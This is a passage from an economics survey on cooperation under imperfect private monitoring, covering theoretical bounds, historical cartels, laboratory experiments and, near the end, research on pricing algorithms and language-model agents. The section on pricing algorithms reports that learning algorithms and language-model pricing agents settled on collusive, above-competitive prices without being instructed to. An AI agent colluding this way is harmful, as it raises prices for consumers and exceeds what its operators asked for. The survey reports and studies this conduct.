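Suppose the error rate is 49 per cent and a player considers defecting in every period. If he is supposed to cooperate almost all the time, his deviation gain is about 0.5. Payoffs lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so their variance cannot exceed 1. Even if the variance is 1, the bound requires δ to be at least 0.994.

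But a variance of 1 would mean that the player spends half his time exploiting his opponent and half being exploited, which is far from steady cooperation. If both players cooperate in 90 per cent of periods, at least one of them has a payoff variance of no more than 0.1225, so the discount factor must be at least 0.9992. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| Error rate ε | Detectability | Minimum δ for mutual cooperation in 90% of periods |
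|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.45 | 0.040 | 0.980 |
| 0.49 | 0.0016 | 0.9992 |

These conditions are necessary, but the true requirements may be higher. When the error rate is below about 15 per cent, the bound adds no restriction, because it is lower than 1/3, the minimum discount factor for cooperation even under perfect monitoring.

If a period is a month, a discount factor of 0.9992 corresponds to discounting the future by about 1 per cent a year, including any chance that the relationship ends. Few firms or governments are that patient. With an error rate of 45 per cent, they could discount by about 22 per cent a year and still cooperate. When signals are close to worthless, small improvements in accuracy therefore greatly reduce the patience that cooperation requires.

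### Why threats compete with one another

A simpler calculation would suggest that much less patience is enough. At an error rate of 49 per cent, cheating changes the rival's signal 2 per cent of the time. If today's signal could cut the cheat's payoff from 1 to 0 in every future period, the threat would deter him at any δ above about 0.96.

That calculation covers only one period. Players can provide a strong incentive in one period by making most of the future depend on that period's signal, but the same future also has to provide incentives in every other period. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof accounts for this in three steps.

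In any single period, a player is deterred from cheating only if the value of their future depends on the signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss from cheating is at most the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of that future value. So the less the signal reveals about cheating, the more the future value must vary with it to deter cheating.

This variation must eventually show up as differences in the player's payoffs. Each new period adds to it, because that period's signal must also affect the future. The second step adds up these contributions and compares the total with the variance of the player's payoffs. The third step averages over all periods to reach the inequality.

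The largest gain from cheating that a player will forgo grows with the square root of 1/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor. Earlier bounds on this gain grew with 1/(1−δ) itself, so they greatly overstated what very patient players could achieve with poor signals.

The bound applies however the players share the information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it for a game in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately tells each player what to do. If cooperation is impossible with such a mediator, it is also impossible when each player sees only his own signal. Even perfect coordination therefore could not make up for the lack of information.

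They also show that patience can make up for poor information, at least when there is a separate public signal about each player. If detectability is large enough compared with 1−δ, and no signal is too rare, the players can reach almost any feasible payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium. This leaves open how much more patience private monitoring requires.

More frequent checks do not necessarily help. If players check twice as often but each check reveals half as much, detectability and 1−δ both fall by half, so their ratio stays the same. Players benefit only if the extra checks give them more information per unit of time.

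### Possible in the limit, impossible today

Matsushima shows that players can cooperate even if their signals are barely better than a coin toss, provided they are patient enough. That result holds signal quality fixed and lets patience increase. It is consistent with Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, which implies that players with such poor signals mostly cannot cooperate when their patience is held fixed.

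Matsushima fixes the error rate and lets the discount factor δ rise towards 1. Some δ below 1 is high enough to support cooperation even when the error rate is 49 or 49.99 per cent. But by the bound, steady cooperation requires δ above 0.9992 at 49 per cent and above 0.9999999 at 49.99 per cent. Sugaya and Wolitzky instead fix δ, and for every δ below 1 some signals are too poor to support cooperation.

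A folk theorem alone therefore cannot show whether two particular players could cooperate. That depends on how often they get new evidence, how strongly cheating affects that evidence, and how long they expect to deal with each other.

### Groups that see only a total

Cheating is especially hard to detect in large groups. Suppose the members of a fishing agreement see only a noisy estimate of the total catch. With ten boats, one boat's cheating may be noticeable, but with a thousand it is too small to distinguish from the noise.

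Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Signals meet the standard if no single player can change the probability of any event by more than a factor of e^κ plus an amount γ, where κ and γ are small. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no player can ever be giving up more than

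δ/(1−δ) × (κ+γ)

in any period by following the equilibrium. If this is small, the players are close to a one-shot equilibrium in every period. Under private monitoring it is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be linked through what they have seen.

In the running example with 49 per cent errors, κ can be 0 and γ is 0.02. The gain from cheating is 0.25 on the new scale, so a player can cooperate for certain in some period only if δ is at least 0.93. This bound is weaker than the 0.9992 above, but it applies to each period separately, not just on average.

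The same formulas give the effect of group size. If the boats see only the average catch, blurred by normally distributed noise, each boat's effect on that average is inversely proportional to the number of boats, so detectability falls with the square of that number. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, a group ten times as large needs a value of 1/(1−δ) about a hundred times as high to deter an equally tempting deviation.

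This is consistent with Yamamoto's theorem for many players, which fixes the size of the group before letting δ approach 1. It also does not apply to every large group. Albert Fink's count of grain cars gave the railway cartel a separate figure for each member, so adding a railway did not make the others harder to monitor.

### Limited memory

Marcin Pęski showed that payoff shocks and limited memory can rule out cooperation however patient the players are. Limited memory here means that each player sorts everything he has seen into a finite number of categories.

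Review strategies need only a finite memory, because a player has to remember only a count, his position in the block and whether he is punishing. But they also need players to be indifferent between two plans at the start of each block, so payoff shocks can undermine them in the same way they can undermine the two-state strategy. The positive theorems assume that there are no such shocks. Real payoffs surely do vary a little, so the theorems may not describe real behaviour.

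### Statistical tests on a shared record

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) turns reviews into an explicit statistical procedure, but for a different kind of monitoring. All players see every action. They agree to randomise in certain proportions, such as cooperating 80 per cent of the time, but cannot see the proportions each player actually uses. A player who defects today may be following the agreement, so the others test whether his record fits it. If it does not, they switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

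The paper offers two versions. The first tests the whole record after every round and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the game lasts. It deters players from permanently changing their proportions, but not from timing their cheating more cleverly. The second tests separate batches of rounds, much like a review strategy. It deters any kind of cheating up to a small margin, but does not limit false alarms over the whole game.

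In the first version, how patient players must be depends on how long they take to detect cheating. If they need a discount factor of 0.5 when they detect it immediately, they need about 0.966 when the expected delay is 20 rounds, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5.

Capitaine and colleagues compare their method to financial audits and to the long-term blood records that anti-doping authorities keep on athletes. In both cases the conduct is hidden, unlike the actions in their model. The method also depends on a public record. All players apply the same test to the same data, so they all know when punishment begins, which they would not learn from private signals.

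## What communication adds, in theory and in real cartels

Players without a public record can create one by telling each other what they saw. Suppose the two traders who exchange crates of fruit announce every month whether the crate they received was good or rotten. Since both hear the announcements, they can agree on when a punishment begins and ends, just as the partners in the shop could by looking at their takings. Each trader still has private evidence, but what they do next depends only on the announcements.

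Two 1998 papers used this idea to prove folk theorems for private monitoring, one by Olivier Compte and the other by Matsushima and Kandori. The second, *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, applies the idea to secret price cutting, where firms can resolve their differing suspicions by reporting what they observed. But the reports are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them, so the firms also need a reason to tell the truth.

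### Why a player might lie

A trader may want to hide rotten fruit or to report it falsely, depending on what a report leads to. If a report makes both traders stop cooperating, he would rather keep quiet about a bad crate, because he believes the other trader packed good fruit and the punishment would hurt them both. If the report instead makes the other trader compensate him, he would like to report rotten fruit every month, even when the fruit is good.

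Matsushima and Kandori's conditions make it possible to remove both motives. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite explain in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2024) that a player's future payoff can then be independent of his own message. Suppose there are three firms, and firm A's sales suggest that B has cut its price and C has not. After A reports this, B gives up some future business to C. A gets the same whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. Little value is wasted, because C gains what B loses.

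This works only if, for any two players, the others' signals show when one of the two has cheated and which one it was. That requires at least three players. With only two, whatever the punished player loses must either go to his accuser, who then has a reason to make false accusations, or be lost to both.

A firm whose payoff does not depend on what it reports has no reason to prefer the truth to a lie. McLean and colleagues therefore studied equilibria in which any deviation that affects the outcome lowers a player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They prove a folk theorem for such equilibria under somewhat weaker conditions on the signals, because they use all the players' messages together. Their theorem also requires that a player whom the others hold to his minimax payoff clearly prefer the action he is meant to take. The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, since in the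 running example a player facing a defector gets 0.5 less by cooperating than by defecting.

Sugaya showed in 2012 that talk also helps when there are only two players. If their messages form a very unlikely combination, nobody can tell which of them lied, so both return to the one-shot equilibrium for a long time. With talk, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above those of the one-shot equilibrium, as long as some player's signals distinguish each player's actions. Two possible signals are enough for two players with two actions each, whereas Sugaya's proof without talk needs at least six.

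### Waiting before talking

Players don't have to report every month. In Compte's equilibria, they withhold what they have seen and disclose it later. Delaying has the same benefit as keeping the shop's ledger closed, but long delays, like long reviews, work only if players are patient.

Players with private signals only need to keep their signals to themselves until the review ends, so that nobody learns early how his own review is going. The shop partners had to stop themselves from reading a ledger that both could open.

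### Evidence that neither firm has alone

In the results so far, messages only help players coordinate their response to evidence they already have. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that comparing players' reports can also reveal cheating that no player could detect from his own signals.

Awaya and Krishna's 2016 paper used Stigler's market with two firms. Each firm sets its price secretly and sees only its own sales, which vary a great deal by chance. The firms' sales tend to rise and fall together when both charge the collusive price, but are less closely related when one undercuts the other. Awaya and Krishna derived this pattern from random differences in what it costs customers to search for a better price.

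In such a market, a firm with low sales cannot easily tell whether its rival has cheated, but it can tell much better by checking whether the two firms' sales match. The firms can therefore report their sales to each other after every period and become more likely to start a price war when the reports do not match.

A price cutter will want to report the sales that an honest firm would have had. But his report has to match his rival's, and he doesn't know what his rival sold. His own sales would have been a good guide if he had kept to the agreed price, but they are a poor one now that he has cut it.

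In a simplified version, each firm reports only whether its sales were above or below average. If the correlation between their sales is 0.98, honest reports agree about 94 per cent of the time. If a price cut lowers the correlation to 0.5 but hardly affects how often the rival's sales are above average, the cheat's best report agrees with the rival's only 67 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of the running example, patient firms that respond only to disagreements can each get about 0.88.

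### A case where cooperation depends on talk

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give an example in which players cannot cooperate at all unless they talk. Its payoffs are double those of the running example, so the figures here are half theirs.

Imagine two researchers who study a new yes-or-no question every month. A researcher who does the work gets the right answer 99 per cent of the time, while one who slacks does no better than a coin toss. Neither ever learns which answer was right. If both work, their answers agree about 98 per cent of the time, but if either slacks, they agree only half the time.

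If the researchers can't talk, each sees only his own answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the other did. Slacking therefore has no effect on how the other behaves later, so both slack every month, however patient they are. Sugaya's folk theorem for games without communication still holds, because it excludes exceptional cases like this one, where different actions produce the same signals.

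Now suppose they announce their answers at the same time and stop cooperating for good after the first disagreement. At a discount factor of 0.9, each gets about 0.85 by working. A researcher who slacks once gets 1.5 immediately, but the answers then disagree half the time, whatever he announces, so his total falls to about 0.53.

He also has no reason to lie after doing the work, because giving the opposite answer would raise the chance of disagreement from 2 per cent to 98 per cent. If the researchers also forgive most disagreements by tossing a weighted coin that both can see, each can get about 0.98.

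The example is deliberately extreme. For instance, it assumes that players don't see their payoffs during the game, although Awaya and Krishna note that it can be changed to remove this assumption.

*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) includes a version in which a player who cheats can still partly predict the other player's report. Each player receives signals at random moments, at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time whatever either player does. Disagreements, in which only one player gets a signal, occur at a rate of 0.01 when both cooperate and 0.1 otherwise. Both g and l are 1, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

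Permanent defection is the only equilibrium without communication, but players who can communicate and change their actions often enough can get a payoff of about 0.89. The loss is again g/(L−1), where L is now the probability of disagreement after cheating divided by its probability when no one cheats. In this example, L is 10.

A player who has cheated and received a signal can be 75 per cent sure that the other player received one too, so he still does best to report truthfully. But disagreements are ten times as frequent as if he had cooperated.

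### What is possible without talk

To show that players need to talk, Awaya and Krishna had to find an upper limit on what they can achieve in silence. They consider a player who defects in every period, whatever he sees. Write η for the most that one player can change the probability of any event in the others' signals, and M for the largest payoff, positive or negative, in the game. The most he can lose by being punished is

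2Mη × δ²/(1−δ).

If he gains more than this while the others carry on as before, the agreement cannot be an equilibrium.

In the running example, a player who always cooperates would gain 0.5 per period by switching to always defecting. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the signals are wrong 49.9 per cent of the time, so that η is 0.002. Without communication, the players' average payoff cannot exceed about 0.1. With communication, it can be close to 1 if their signals nearly always agree when both cooperate and agree much less often when one defects.

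The bounds from Pai and colleagues and from Sugaya and Wolitzky hold whether or not players can communicate, so neither can show what communication adds. Awaya and Krishna's bound applies only when players cannot communicate.

Talk does not help if the signals are more closely correlated when both players slack. Suppose the researchers' answers nearly always agree when both slack, but agree only half the time otherwise. A researcher who is supposed to work can then slack and report the result of a coin toss. Whatever the other does, the reports look just as they would if he had worked, so nobody can deter him.

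In some other games, players can cooperate without communicating even though nobody can detect cheating. Awaya and Krishna describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 10 if both choose the same action. Otherwise, the winner gets 11 and the loser gets 0. After a match, both players receive the same random signal, which they use to choose their next action. After a mismatch, their signals are unrelated.

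A player who deviates gains 1 today but no longer knows what the other will play. This loss of coordination deters him if δ is at least 3/11, even though the other player never notices the deviation.

### How the lysine and citric acid cartels worked

Real cartels communicate for other reasons too. In *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, Levenstein and Suslow list three uses of communication: agreeing on terms, enforcing them and keeping new firms out.

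Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, focus on enforcement. They draw mainly on European Commission decisions against cartels that sold to industrial customers. Sellers negotiated privately with each buyer, so they did not know their rivals' prices or sales.

The five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, colluded from the early 1990s until mid-1995, agreeing on prices and on how much each could sell. For 1992, Ajinomoto's worldwide quota was 73,500 tons and Archer Daniels Midland's was 48,000. Every month, the companies phoned or mailed their sales figures to an Ajinomoto executive, who compiled a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

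The five largest producers of citric acid ran a similar cartel over roughly the same period. They set market shares according to average sales in the previous three years and reported monthly to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, one of the members. A firm that exceeded its quota had to buy from the others the following year. At a meeting in November 1991, for example, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

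Roche collected the other four firms' figures before adding its own. This would be a problem in equilibria that depend on matching reports, because a cheat who reports last could copy the others. As a further safeguard, the citric acid cartel had independent Swiss auditors check the reported sales.

But auditors could not remove the temptation to underreport sales. A firm can prove a sale with an invoice, but it has no comparable way to prove that it made no others. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, equal to almost 5 per cent of its 1992 quota. Cheil, another lysine producer, told the European Commission that it had given its rivals misleading figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz still consider the lysine agreement largely successful, and production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan.

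Similar arrangements existed long before. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid 4 dollars per excess ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received 2 dollars for each missing ton.

### Why firms might report their sales honestly

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports selling. Suppose five firms agree on 10 cents a pound. A firm that sells a pound pays 10 cents and forgoes the 2.5 cents it would have received if another firm had made the sale. Each pound it sells therefore costs it 12.5 cents more than it would without the payments, so it has less reason to undercut its rivals. If firms normally add a fixed margin to their costs, they all raise their prices by 12.5 cents. The payments cancel out on average, so the firms keep the extra profit.

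A firm could still save 10 cents by leaving a pound out of its report. To prevent this, the firms make the agreement more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, by enough that leaving out a pound costs a firm at least 10 cents in expected future profits. If firms overstate their sales, the total may exceed what the whole market could have bought, which also puts the agreement at risk.

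Keeping firms honest means that the cartel sometimes collapses because demand really was low. This risk lowers each firm's expected profit by 10 cents for every pound by which demand falls short of its maximum. Suppose the market can buy at most 100 million pounds per period and buys 95 million on average. The higher price earns each firm about 2.4 million dollars per period, and the risk of collapse costs it 0.5 million. Very patient firms therefore keep about 79 per cent of the gain from collusion. They keep 56 per cent if average demand is 90 million pounds, and nothing if it is 80 million.

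More generally, with n firms, average demand must exceed (n−1)/n of the maximum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many cartels meet this condition, because firms can usually foresee most changes in demand for industrial commodities. They also believe the system would still work if firms reported or paid less often. Actual cartels often did so, perhaps to keep the payments small and avoid attention.

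The model fits the quotas, reports and payments well. There is much less evidence that firms feared a collapse when reported sales were low, since cartels rarely seem to have discussed this openly. Even the steel agreement did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay. The hidden lysine sales show that at least two firms did not follow the model's truthful strategy.

### Discussing suspicions in the Sugar Institute

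Firms can also use meetings to discuss whether a suspicious event was cheating. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied this in a 2001 paper on the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners between the world wars. They had detailed notes of its weekly meetings.

The Institute standardised the refiners' business practices to make price cuts easier to recognise, but it did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, members worked out how the rules applied to new situations, explained actions that others might mistake for cheating, and tried to establish whether suspected breaches had occurred.

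Refiners did sometimes cheat, but the others retaliated only mildly. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms never cheat but still fight price wars. The refiners could investigate a suspicion before retaliating, and so avoid punishing a member for a misunderstanding. But meetings can help in this way only if members do not accept every excuse.

### Cartels that kept their figures secret

Some cartels avoided sharing each firm's sales figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe how producers of isostatic graphite passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its own sales. Each firm could then use the total to work out its own market share, but not anyone else's. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only totals. These cartels were plainly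 illegal, so they are unlikely to have withheld the details to comply with competition law.

Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this by separating three effects of information. It helps firms detect cheating and adapt their collusive prices to the market, but it also helps a firm choose the most profitable moment to cheat.

The third effect can dominate when firms divide the market and each stays in its own territory. The soda ash producers Solvay and ICI did this for at least 17 years, as *Communication and Market Sharing* recounts. Solvay supplied continental western Europe and ICI supplied the United Kingdom.

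Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that a firm notices if a rival enters its home market, and that it can set the best price there without knowing about demand elsewhere. Detailed figures from other markets then don't help the firm monitor rivals or set prices. But if booms tend to last, the firm can use a rival's recent sales to tell when that rival's market is worth invading.

For example, suppose each firm earns 1 per month at home, and booms and slumps are equally likely. Invading the other's market would bring in an extra 3 in a boom or 1 in a slump, but would end all profits from the following month on. A firm that cannot tell whether there is a boom expects to gain 2 from an invasion, so it stays out if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. If last month's figures reveal a boom, it stays out only if δ is at least 3/4. When δ is 0.7, the firms can collude if they keep their sales secret but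 not if they share them.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples that include all three effects, cartels do best with more information when firms are patient, because a patient firm is less tempted by a boom in its rival's market. They do best with less information when demand is persistent, because old sales figures are then more useful to a firm looking for a chance to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that secrecy can help even if demand never changes, because a collusive agreement may go through periods when cheating is especially tempting.

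They find several cartels that combined separate home markets with limited information, but they describe the statistical link between the two as weak.

The case for keeping sales figures private depends on firms being able to detect cheating without them. Lysine producers could not, because a rival's secret discount to a shared customer might look like bad luck. In the choline chloride cartel, European producers agreed to leave North America, and North American producers agreed to leave Europe. But three of the European firms also agreed on market shares among themselves, with compensation for any firm whose rivals exceeded their shares. A single cartel can thus need sales figures to police some members even if others are separated by territory, where cheating is easy to see.

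### What competition authorities look for

Competition authorities generally treat exchanges of individual firms' prices, costs or sales as harmful to competition but allow firms to share industry totals. The reasoning, given in Awaya and Krishna's *Information exchange in cartels* (2020), is that firms find it hard to collude if they cannot identify who cut prices.

This reasoning has limits. With only two firms, each can find the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. A cartel also doesn't always need to know who cheated, since it can threaten to punish the whole group, as with Green and Porter's trigger price. Firms that have divided up the market may even collude more easily if they see only totals.

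In a 2021 paper, Awaya warns authorities to be careful about messages between firms even when nobody can verify them, since they can make collusion possible where silent firms would have to compete.

Harrington and Skrzypacz suggest looking for three signs together in markets where prices are private: an exchange of sales reports, possibly through a trade association; sales or payments between rivals that compensate firms for selling too little; and occasional price wars. Sales between rivals are common in many of these industries, which made them a good way for cartels to hide compensation.

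## How people and AI agents behave in experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what every player did and saw, while cartel records rarely show what each firm knew when it decided to punish. Subjects sit at separate computers and play a prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner. After each round, the computer ends the game with a fixed probability. The probability that the game continues, called the continuation probability, serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, the subjects start a new one with new partners.

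### Cooperation under three kinds of monitoring

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping the payoffs the same. Subjects cooperated under all three. With noisy signals, their strategies were more complex and more lenient, meaning they did not always punish a single bad signal.

The detailed figures come from the working-paper version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), which had 206 subjects. The continuation probability was 0.9, the error rate was 0.1, and the signals were independent. On average, a subject earned 42.2 points if both cooperated, 19.8 if both defected, 50.2 as a lone defector and 11.8 as a lone cooperator. This makes g and l both about 0.36, compared with 0.5 in the running example.

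| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round (last four games) | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds (last four games) | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing "defected" | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing "cooperated" | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Over all rounds, cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from cooperation under either of the other monitoring conditions. Partners also coordinated after the first round of a private-monitoring game, choosing the same action about 12 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing independently.

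In theory, a player with independent signals should ignore a bad one if he is sure that his partner cooperated. These subjects had good reason to doubt this, because 39 per cent of them defected in the first round. A subject who cooperated and then saw the signal "defected" could be about 85 per cent confident that it was right. Sekiguchi's equilibrium relies on the same kind of initial doubt, created by having each player randomise. In the laboratory, the doubt can come from differences in how subjects play.

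### Inferring strategies from choices

A subject's choices do not directly reveal his strategy. Someone who cooperates in every round may be playing grim trigger and never have had cause to punish. Experimenters therefore use a statistical method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. They list candidate strategies and work out the choice each implies in every situation a subject faced. They assume that each subject follows one strategy but sometimes makes a mistake. The method then finds the share of each strategy in the population and the rate of mistakes that together make the observed choices most likely.

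For example, suppose 45 of a subject's 50 choices match one strategy and 30 match another. If people carry out their strategies correctly 85 per cent of the time, roughly the rate Aoyagi and colleagues estimated under private monitoring, these choices are about 200 billion times as likely under the first strategy as under the second. The method can therefore distinguish strategies well when they prescribe different actions often enough.

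Aoyagi and colleagues classed 33 per cent of strategies as lenient under perfect monitoring, 48 per cent under public monitoring and 51 per cent under private monitoring. The three most common strategies under private monitoring were permanent defection, a version of the grim trigger that is set off only by three bad signals in a row, and a strategy based on a running score. In the last of these, the player adds a point for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, within limits, and cooperates as long as the total is zero or higher. This strategy resembles a simple review strategy, except that the player acts on the score in every round.

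The results depend on which candidate strategies the analysis includes. Aoyagi and colleagues included only strategies without randomisation. As a result, a subject who cooperates after about half of his bad signals appears to be counting them, though he could equally be choosing at random.

### More accurate signals and stronger retaliation

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, added many randomised strategies to the list of candidate strategies. They estimated that about 70 per cent of their subjects used some form of generous tit-for-tat, in which a player reacts only to the latest signal and is more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one. On this reading, people forgive bad signals at random and do not wait for more evidence.

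Their 108 subjects in Tokyo each played three games with signals right 90 per cent of the time and three with signals right 60 per cent of the time. The continuation probability was 29/30, so games lasted 30 rounds on average. A subject earned 60 points if both cooperated, 15 if both defected, 70 as a lone defector and 5 as a lone cooperator. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own score by 10 points and raised his partner's by 55. The experimenters kept the loss this small so that a cooperative equilibrium would exist even with the poor signals.

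Kayaba and colleagues measured retaliation by how much more often subjects cooperated after a good signal than after a bad one. In a belief-free equilibrium of this kind, players must retaliate more when signals are less accurate, but the subjects retaliated less.

| | 90% accurate signals | 60% accurate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 67% | 36% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 85% | 44% |
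| Cooperation after a bad signal | 34% | 27% |
| Observed retaliation (percentage points) | 51 | 17 |
| Retaliation in the belief-free equilibrium | 24 | 94 |

With accurate signals, cooperating raises the chance that the partner sees a good signal by 80 percentage points. If the partner reacts only to the latest signal, this makes them about 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which is worth about 22 points to the player. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 10 points, so it is worthwhile. With poor signals, the same calculation gives a benefit of less than 2 points, so permanent defection earns more.

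Cooperative subjects see more good signals, so they count for more in these averages. The conclusion is the same when every subject counts equally, with retaliation at 35 percentage points for accurate signals and 14 for poor ones. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that subjects reacted more strongly to the last signal under perfect monitoring than under noisy monitoring, again contrary to the belief-free prediction. They suggest that people retaliate more readily when the other player's intention is clear.

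Kayaba and colleagues also checked whether subjects compensate for poor signals by looking further back, as players do in a review strategy. They found no sign of this. Signals from two rounds earlier had a small effect on choices when monitoring was accurate and an even smaller one when it was poor.

### When a shared history matters

Aoyagi and colleagues found that making signals private did little to reduce cooperation, but their payoffs favoured cooperation. Each time a subject cooperated, his partner gained 3.8 times what it cost him. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compares several sets of payoffs and finds that subjects cooperate more with public signals than with private ones only when this ratio is low. When it is low, they are also more lenient and forgiving with public signals.

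However, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found no such difference when subjects could not communicate, in games that were also unfavourable to cooperation. A subject earned 27 points if both cooperated, 19 if both defected, 35 as a lone defector and 3 as a lone cooperator, so g was 1 and l was 2. Cooperation was low under all three kinds of monitoring, and may have been too unattractive for a shared history to make any difference.

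### What subjects do when they can talk

Dvorak and Fehrler were mainly interested in communication. They divided 458 subjects among nine groups, combining each of the three kinds of monitoring with no communication, a two-minute chat before the game, or that chat plus 40 seconds of chat before every later round. The continuation probability was 0.8 and the error rate 0.1.

A single chat before the game raised cooperation, averaged over all seven games, by 53 percentage points under perfect monitoring, 39 under public monitoring and 44 under private monitoring. About half the subjects proposed mutual cooperation, but very few pairs discussed what to do after a bad signal. When signals were noisy, cooperation fell as the game went on, unless players could keep talking.

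| | Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, chat before the game only | Fall with a chat before every round |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect monitoring** | 10 points | None |
| **Public monitoring** | 31 points | 8 points |
| **Private monitoring** | 35 points | Less than 1 point |

In the last three games, cooperation under both kinds of noisy monitoring fell by 36 percentage points after a single chat and by 12 or 13 points with repeated chats. The statistical evidence for this difference was weaker in those three games than across all seven.

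Repeated talk helped about as much under public monitoring, where subjects already saw the same signals, as under private monitoring, so it must do more than create a shared record. Heller's work on stability had suggested that it should matter most under private monitoring, where players have no other shared record. With repeated chats, subjects were more willing to overlook a bad signal. Under private monitoring, subjects who had just cooperated and seen the signal "defected" cooperated again 73 per cent of the time with repeated chats, compared with 59 per cent after a single chat and 43 per cent with no chat.

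Subjects under private monitoring exchanged information, but less systematically than in models where every player reports every signal. They reported a signal in 37 per cent of the possible cases, and 96 per cent of these reports were true. When they had received the signal "defected", they mentioned it 45 per cent of the time. When a player's partner had received a bad signal about him, he claimed to have cooperated in 31 per cent of cases, and only three quarters of these claims were true. Most players still kept cooperating after such conversations. After the first bad signal, players were more likely to express disappointment and accuse each other of cheating, but they hardly ever punished each other verbally.

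### Comparing signals

Communication has a more demanding role in Awaya and Krishna's models, because players have to detect cheating by comparing reports. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested whether people can make this comparison. Both players saw both signals, as if everyone had reported truthfully.

In one group, the two signals always matched if the players chose the same action, although both were wrong 20 per cent of the time. If only one player defected, the signals were independent and differed 68 per cent of the time. A mismatch therefore showed that one player had defected, and the player who had cooperated knew it was the other. In a second group, the signals were always independent. The values of g, l and the continuation probability were all 0.8. Bao and colleagues analysed the choices of 136 of their 144 subjects.

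With matching signals, players can sustain full cooperation at any continuation probability above 0.54 by using a grim trigger that responds only to a mismatch. With independent signals, an ordinary grim trigger needs a probability of 0.81, slightly more than the experiment provided. Ely and Välimäki's belief-free strategy needs only about 0.74 with these payoffs, so Bao and colleagues' claim that no cooperative equilibrium exists with independent signals is too strong.

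More than half of the subjects with matching signals understood the value of a mismatch and used it, mostly as a trigger for permanent defection. This better evidence made their punishment more accurate, but they did not cooperate more than the subjects with independent signals, because a single mismatch ended cooperation. Subjects with independent signals could never be sure that a partner had cheated, and they overlooked many bad signals.

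### Pricing algorithms

Firms increasingly leave pricing to software, and economists have tested whether such software can learn to collude. In 2021, Emilio Calvano and co-authors placed simple learning algorithms in a market modelled on Green and Porter's, in which all firms see the same noisy price. Each algorithm experimented with its choices and kept a running estimate of what each choice was worth in a given situation. After long training, the algorithms learned to collude, although nobody had instructed them to and they could not communicate. They started temporary price wars when the price fell, whether the cause was a rival's cheating or weak demand.

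Language models need no such training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. But those agents could see each other's past prices, and Calvano's algorithms all saw the same public price. Neither experiment shows whether software can collude when each firm has only its own private evidence.

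### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies private information in a population of language-model agents. The agents play a donation game in pairs, in which one agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Both then move to new partners, the donor becomes a recipient, and no two agents meet twice. A donor can therefore gain from giving only if agents other than the recipient reward the donation.

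Without gossip, only the recipient learns what the donor did. With gossip, the recipient publishes a message about it that everyone can read, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models from 2024 or 2025. They told every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
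|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

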